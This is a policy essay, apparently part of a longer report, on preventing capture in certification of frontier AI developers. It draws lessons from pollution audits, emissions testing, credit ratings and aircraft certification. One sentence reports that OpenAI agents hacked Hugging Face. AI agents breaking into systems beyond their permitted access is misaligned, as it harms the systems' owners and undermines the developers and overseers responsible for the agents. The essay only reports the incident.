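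The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) describes AI assurance as fragmented and largely ad hoc, and Tech Policy Press reports that many assessor organizations are relatively small. Anthropic says that a mature system of independent evaluation does not yet exist. Brundage and colleagues suggest accrediting assessors and training academic researchers, who already have many of the technical skills. In the meantime, a lead assessor could hire specialist firms but remain responsible for the whole result, so that no risk is missed because each firm assumes another is checking it.

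A shortage of assessors would pressure the agency to extend old certificates. If no qualified assessor were free when Northgate's certificate expired, Northgate would lose its protection through no fault of its own. The agency should probably still let the certificate lapse, because an extension would shield Northgate from lawsuits over practices that nobody had recently examined.

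## Preventing capture by the firms being certified

The shortage of assessors makes capture more likely, because an agency that has only two can hardly afford to lose one. Northgate could bend a program in its favor by several routes, and none of them requires a bribe:

1. Money. Northgate chooses Ashby, pays it and can replace it next year.
2. Jobs. Engineers move between developers, assessors and the agency, and may not want to offend a future employer.
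3. Knowledge. Ashby and the agency learn about frontier models mainly from the companies that build them.
4. The code. Developers help to write the requirements and can press for ones they already meet.

### Two theories of capture

In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that industries usually acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. A few firms may each gain millions from a favorable rule, so they lobby hard for it, while each member of the public loses too little to notice. Stigler was thinking largely of rules that keep out competitors, such as licensing requirements.

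A regulator that deals with the same firms for years can win their cooperation, but the same familiarity makes it easier to capture. In their 1992 book, *Responsive Regulation*, Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite therefore proposed giving public-interest groups a formal role. A group would see what the regulator sees, join its negotiations with firms and have the same power to take a firm to court. A firm would then have to win over the group as well as the regulator. Because firms might win over the group too, Ayres and Braithwaite wanted rival groups to be able to compete for the role.

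### What AI policy experts expect

Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, report on 17 interviews with AI policy experts in early 2024. They count industry influence as capture only if the resulting policy harms the public interest. By this definition, a developer that persuades an agency to drop a useless test has not captured the agency.

Most of the experts feared that industry would secure weak rules or none. Only three discussed rules that shut out competitors, the danger Stigler emphasized. In 15 interviews, experts named agenda-setting as an important way for industry to influence policy. Companies set the agenda when they steer officials towards certain risks or publish voluntary policies that legislators then treat as the starting point. A code based on developers' existing frameworks would be open to this influence from the first draft. In nine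 interviews, experts mentioned information management, such as withholding facts about how a company built its model.

Experts also described how people's careers can give a company influence. One recalled that a top aide to Senator Chuck Schumer had joined Microsoft, which was then the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first AI forum. Another thought that private auditors adopt the industry's outlook partly by attending the same events as people in the industry.

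Most interviewees did not believe that industry had already captured American AI policy. The sample was small and included nobody who worked for a developer of general-purpose models. The interviews took place before the state laws on frontier AI, so they cover attempts to influence legislation better than attempts to influence enforcement.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence on how to pay assessors comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, which requires highly polluting factories to commission a private audit every year. Each factory normally chooses and pays its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state regulator to randomly place about half of 473 factories in a reformed system for two years (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

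| | Ordinary system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The factory | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The factory | A central pool |
| Typical fee | 24,000 rupees | 45,000 rupees |
| Checks on the auditor | Very little oversight | Independent engineers repeated 20% of readings, unannounced |
| False reports of compliance | 29% | About 6% |

In the second year, the researchers also paid auditors for accuracy. Those whose readings best matched the repeat readings earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

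The factories responded to the more honest audits by polluting less. Their average pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest factories, which had the most to fear from the regulator. Some audit firms worked in both systems at once and reported more truthfully in the reformed one, so the improvement in reporting came from better incentives.

Under the ordinary system, no firm could audit a factory for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify an auditor that filed inaccurate reports. These rules were sensible, but they did not prevent widespread false reporting while factories could choose a lenient auditor. Factories could buy a report for as little as 10,000 rupees, far less than it cost to take the readings, so some auditors presumably never took them.

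Duflo and colleagues introduced the reforms as a package, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. Gujarat's auditors also had an easier task than Ashby would. Two engineers sampling the same chimney in the same month should get similar results, but competent assessors might disagree about whether Northgate's safeguards are adequate.

### Competition and leniency

Ball expects competing operators to develop better tests. Competition can also make inspectors lenient. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) found this in a study of 28 million emissions tests at about 11,400 licensed stations in New York State. Stations could not compete on price, which the state fixed, but drivers could choose a station likely to pass their car. A driver whose car failed was 11 percent less likely to return the following year.

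Each additional competitor within 0.2 miles was associated with a pass rate about 0.09 percentage points higher, after adjustment for the car's age, mileage and model. Because 7 percent of cars failed, this amounts to passing roughly one in 80 of the cars that would otherwise have failed. Stations that tested only their own organization's vehicles showed no such pattern, which suggests that the pressure came from competition for customers. New stations were the most likely to respond to competition with leniency.

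In 2010, New York carried out nearly 7,000 audits of its inspection stations, revoked 66 licenses and suspended 109, yet leniency still increased with competition. Making the standard stricter may not solve the problem either. Pierce and Snyder found in *Discretion and manipulation by experts* that when a state tightened its emissions limits, more than half of the cars newly at risk of failing passed anyway.

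Credit ratings look more like frontier certification, because a few agencies assess large companies that pay them. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, studied the effect of a third agency, Fitch, taking business from Moody's and Standard & Poor's. Fitch's share of corporate bond ratings in a typical industry rose from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007. Where its share grew, the two older agencies gave higher ratings, and their ratings predicted defaults less well. In one analysis, when Fitch's share was low, companies that Standard & Poor's rated as risky were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it rated as safe. When Fitch's share was high, they were only 2.2 times as likely.

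Other researchers dispute part of this. Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, adjusted for unobserved differences between industries and found no relation between Fitch's market share and ratings. For government bonds, *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* found that the older agencies' ratings rose after Fitch gained market share but fell after DBRS, a smaller agency, gained share. It also found that regulatory pressure weakened agencies' tendency to inflate ratings to win business. The ratings evidence is mixed, and the New York evidence is stronger but comes from a market with thousands of inspectors. This evidence gives a government agency little reason to license a second operator merely to create competition for clients.

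### When an industry inspects itself

American chemical companies started Responsible Care in the late 1980s, after the 1984 disaster at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India. Members of the industry's main trade association had to adopt the program's environmental and safety codes, but the program did not require outside inspections or set explicit penalties for violations. In a 2000 study, the management scholars Andrew King and Michael Lenox compared members' toxic emissions with those of other chemical companies. Members polluted more than others in the same line of business, and they improved more slowly after the program began.

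The comparison cannot prove that joining slowed members' improvement, since dirtier companies may have joined to protect their reputations and may have found it harder to improve. But it shows that a well-known industry code can exist for years without its members outperforming nonmembers.

Aircraft certification has a demanding legal standard and a government regulator, but it too suffered from a conflict of interest. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets Boeing employees do some of its certification work while Boeing pays their salaries. This means the agency doesn't have to hire an expert on every system, and American aviation had an excellent safety record for much of the time it relied on this delegation. Then two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose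 down because of a faulty sensor reading.

An international panel of aviation authorities concluded in 2019 that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to judge Boeing's certification work independently. The House transportation committee's 2020 report added that FAA managers had sometimes overruled their own experts after Boeing objected. It also cited a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39 percent of the responding employees who did certification work perceived potential undue pressure. Congress then required the FAA to approve the people who do certification work and prohibited companies from interfering with them.

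Ashby would at least not be part of Northgate. But if the agency cannot follow a technical argument without Northgate's help, it may miss the same kind of mistake.

### Developers' ties to their evaluators

AI developers currently decide who evaluates them and on what terms. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) write that outside evaluations usually happen because a company agrees to one or pays for it. They also note that Anthropic worked with the consulting firm Accenture to create an evaluation practice. They work for AI evaluation organizations, which would gain from the guaranteed funding the paper recommends.

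An evaluator that takes no money from developers still depends on them for access to their models. METR has diversified its donors, according to the newsletter *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, but it can test unreleased models only because companies choose to let it. METR says developers have also given it free use of their models for its evaluations and research. An evaluator in this position might worry about losing access to the next model after a harsh report.

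*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) found a similar limit in 12 African AI evaluation projects. It compared who designed each one with who controlled the computing power, data, funding and model access. Evaluators that designed the tests but did not control these resources never achieved more than partial independence.

In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR thanks Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for giving it more access and editorial independence than earlier evaluators had. But METR and Redwood Research could not query the model involved when they investigated the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026).

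None of this proves that an evaluator has softened a finding. Nobody has yet run the equivalent of the Gujarat experiment on AI evaluators, so outsiders cannot tell how much these ties affect their findings.

### Pooled fees and assigned assessors

The reform with the best evidence behind it is to have developers pay into a fund and have someone else choose their assessors. Kalkar and colleagues propose that a fund administrator collect the fees, assign the assessors and pay them. A separate part of the supervising body would decide who qualifies as an assessor, and neither developers nor assessors would help govern the fund.

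Suppose five developers each need an assessor, and one of the three available is known to be lenient. If developers can choose, all five might choose the lenient one. If the administrator assigns assessors at random, the lenient one would get one or two developers on average, and being lenient would not increase that number.

At $3 million per developer, the fund would need $15 million a year, plus administration. Developers would probably pay more than in a market where assessors cut corners, just as Gujarat's central pool paid more for its audits. The main difficulty is that a safe harbor program is voluntary. Gujarat's factories risked closure if they did not submit an audit, but Northgate could leave after drawing a strict assessor, and the fund would lose a fifth of its income. A legislature could prevent this by charging every frontier developer, whether or not it joined, so that leaving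 would save no money. The agency could also make developers commit to the program before they learn who will assess them, and publish the names of any that withdraw.

Existing institutions offer only partial models. Kalkar and colleagues cite the board that oversees American auditors. Compulsory fees from public companies fund the board, but each company still hires its own auditor. They also cite Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about users' posts. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust for it, but the board still depends on Meta to add money.

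If Ashby is the only qualified certifier, random assignment is pointless, but Northgate cannot shop around either. The agency would then have to set the fee and watch for delays, since Ashby would have no competitors. The law should also give Ashby a right of access to models, and the fund should buy its computing power, so that Ashby does not depend on Northgate's goodwill for either.

### Rotating the assessors

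Rotation makes an assessor less worried about losing a client, because it will lose the client anyway. Gujarat's three-year limit shows that rotation achieves little if the company picks the replacement. After the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, American legislators considered requiring companies to rotate audit firms but decided against it, although three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supported the idea.

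A new assessor has to learn how Northgate works, and Northgate's staff have to explain it again. If that takes a team of eight people two months, each change uses 16 person-months of work by specialists, who are very scarce. With only two assessors, Ashby would also know that Northgate was coming back in three years. The assessor could instead change only the person leading the assessment every few years, which would take less time. That would break up personal loyalties but wouldn't reduce the assessor's interest in keeping the client, so it works best alongside pooled fees.

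### Repeating a sample of the tests

The agency could adopt Gujarat's repeat readings with few changes. With five developers, repeating some tests from every assessment makes more sense than repeating one whole assessment. If Ashby ran 200 tests and invented the results of five, an agency that repeated 40 at random would have about a two-thirds chance of catching at least one invented result. If testing accounts for half the cost of a $3 million assessment, repeating a fifth of the tests for all five developers would cost about $1.5 million a year.

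Northgate would have to keep the exact version of the model that Ashby tested, because a later one might behave differently. Even the same version can answer a question differently each time, so a mismatch would not always mean Ashby had been careless. The agency should look for a pattern of errors that favor the client, as the researchers did in Gujarat.

A safe harbor program also needs someone independent to repeat the assessors' tests. In Gujarat, engineering colleges rechecked the factory audits. The colleges never audited factories of that type themselves, so they were not competing with the auditors. If AI has only two assessors and they check each other's work, each might go easy on the other in the hope of similar treatment, or exaggerate the other's mistakes. A government laboratory such as CAISI would be a better choice.

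Repeating tests cannot reveal a danger that nobody tested for. Kalkar and colleagues suggest slipping simulated cases into evaluators' routine work. For example, with the agency's approval, Northgate could weaken a safeguard on an internal copy of its model to see whether Ashby noticed. Kalkar and colleagues would also have the supervising body review the reasoning in selected assessments and make the assessor redo unsupported work at its own expense.

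### Publishing the results

Public reporting lets outsiders notice when a program is lenient, but someone has to read the reports and be able to act on them. Most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed doubted that transparency rules would be enough to curb industry influence.

A program for frontier AI has to publish its assessors' reports. In a large market, an agency could instead publish each assessor's pass rate and investigate the assessors with the highest rates. But a pass rate reveals little about an assessor with two clients, since both might deserve to pass. Charnock and colleagues recommend detailed reports at least quarterly, in which the evaluator says whether any redactions affected its conclusions.

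However, a published report may help criminals find weaknesses. The agency could withhold the technical details until Northgate has fixed the problems, but it should set a deadline for publishing them. Otherwise, Northgate could keep an embarrassing finding secret by leaving the problem unfixed.

### Cooling-off periods and financial ties

European and Californian rules already impose waiting periods on people who move between assessors and the companies they assess. None of the studies described here tested whether these periods make assessors stricter. The experts interviewed in 2024 disagreed about how serious the problem was in AI policy. Some expected it to grow once agencies had rules to enforce, because companies would want to hire the people who wrote them.

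Barring recent employees of frontier developers from assessing any developer would shrink an already small pool of assessors. Suppose 100 people are qualified to assess the five frontier developers, and 60 of them left one of those developers within the past two years, 12 from each. A ban on assessing any developer would leave only 40 assessors, while a ban on assessing their former employer would leave 88 for each developer. The narrower rule seems better, although a former employee of a competitor may have a grudge against the developer being assessed or own shares in the competitor.

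Brundage and colleagues would bar the lead auditor from directly owning shares in the audited company and require everyone else on the audit to disclose theirs. They chose a limited ban because many frontier AI experts own such shares. Anyone whose opinion could decide whether Northgate passes should probably sell their shares or step aside, even if someone else leads the assessment.

A simpler safeguard is to ban assessors from selling advice to the developers they assess. Otherwise, an assessor might pass a developer to win a larger consulting contract, or report problems that it could then charge to fix. Kalkar and colleagues would prohibit such sales, much as American law bars financial auditors from selling certain services to the companies they audit. Small assessors would lose income they may need to survive, so the fund would have to pay enough for assessment alone. The agency also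 needs a waiting period before its own officials can join certified firms, and may have to pay them during it to recruit good people.

### Making careless assessors pay

Neither the Gujarat trial nor the New York study tested whether the threat of lawsuits makes assessors more careful, but the history of credit ratings suggests that liability can be hard to impose in an industry with few assessors. In 2010 Congress made rating agencies more liable for ratings that appeared in the legal documents for new bonds. The agencies responded by refusing to let companies include their ratings in those documents. This threatened to halt sales of bonds backed by car loans and similar debts, so the SEC stopped enforcing its rule that the documents include ratings.

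Two AI assessors would have similar power to refuse, and one large judgment could put either out of business. A cap based on Ashby's fees would reduce both dangers. Ashby could also have to repay the fee for any assessment that the agency finds seriously deficient, which would apply even if nobody had been hurt. The main drawback would be that reports become more defensive.

### Seats for public-interest groups

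A group representing hospitals or consumers could fill the role that Ayres and Braithwaite proposed. Its most important power would be the right to challenge a certificate in court, because otherwise the agency could ignore the group's objections. The evidence for the proposal is mostly argument and examples, and no study comparable to the Gujarat experiment has tested it.

A group would need technical staff to make good use of its access. Three specialists might cost $1 million a year, which the fund could pay. They would probably come from the same small pool as Ashby's and the agency's. Northgate would worry about leaks, so the group could accept the same secrecy rules as the assessor, as long as it could still report a danger to the agency or a judge.

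Public-interest groups can also help industry without meaning to. The R Street Institute, a think tank, argues that when such groups persuade lawmakers to see a new technology mainly as a source of harm, they give lobbyists an opening to shape the resulting rules. For example, a consumer group might support an expensive test that large developers could afford and a new competitor could not. Having several groups compete for the seat every few years would help if enough of them had the necessary expertise.

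### Capture of the government, and what industry knows

Some of these remedies give the agency more power, which makes it a more attractive target. Ball argues that a central AI regulator would face pressure from many groups outside the AI industry, since lawyers, teachers, media companies and health care providers may want rules that protect them from competition with AI. He adds that in recent decades technology companies have seldom lobbied for rules to keep out competitors.

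The government may also have aims that conflict with safety. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) describes the regulator itself as a possible threat and cites recent reversals in American policy, including the decision to turn the federal AI safety institute into CAISI. An administration that wanted faster releases could tell the agency to assign lenient assessors, and one that disliked a developer could tell it to assign that developer harsh ones.

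These are good reasons to limit officials' discretion, but not to let developers choose their own assessors. A licensed operator still answers to the agency, so private certification adds a second body that interest groups can influence. Random assignment helps against both dangers because neither officials nor Northgate can choose the assessor. The law could also fix the fund's fees for several years, so that neither a hostile legislature nor an angry developer could quickly cut off its money.

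Excluding industry altogether would force the code's drafters to guess how developers build and use models. Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal, points out in a policy brief that each way of sharing this knowledge has drawbacks. Lending company staff to an agency builds expertise but raises concerns about their loyalties, and how well an advisory council works depends on who sits on it.

The Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution, takes money from both the US Environmental Protection Agency and vehicle makers. According to Kalkar and colleagues, it has separate research and review committees, which evaluate projects independently of the sponsors and of each other. A committee writing an AI code could work in a similar way, with developers allowed to submit data and objections but not to vote. If a developer complained that a proposed hacking test would also flag harmless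 programs, the committee could check by running the test on some.
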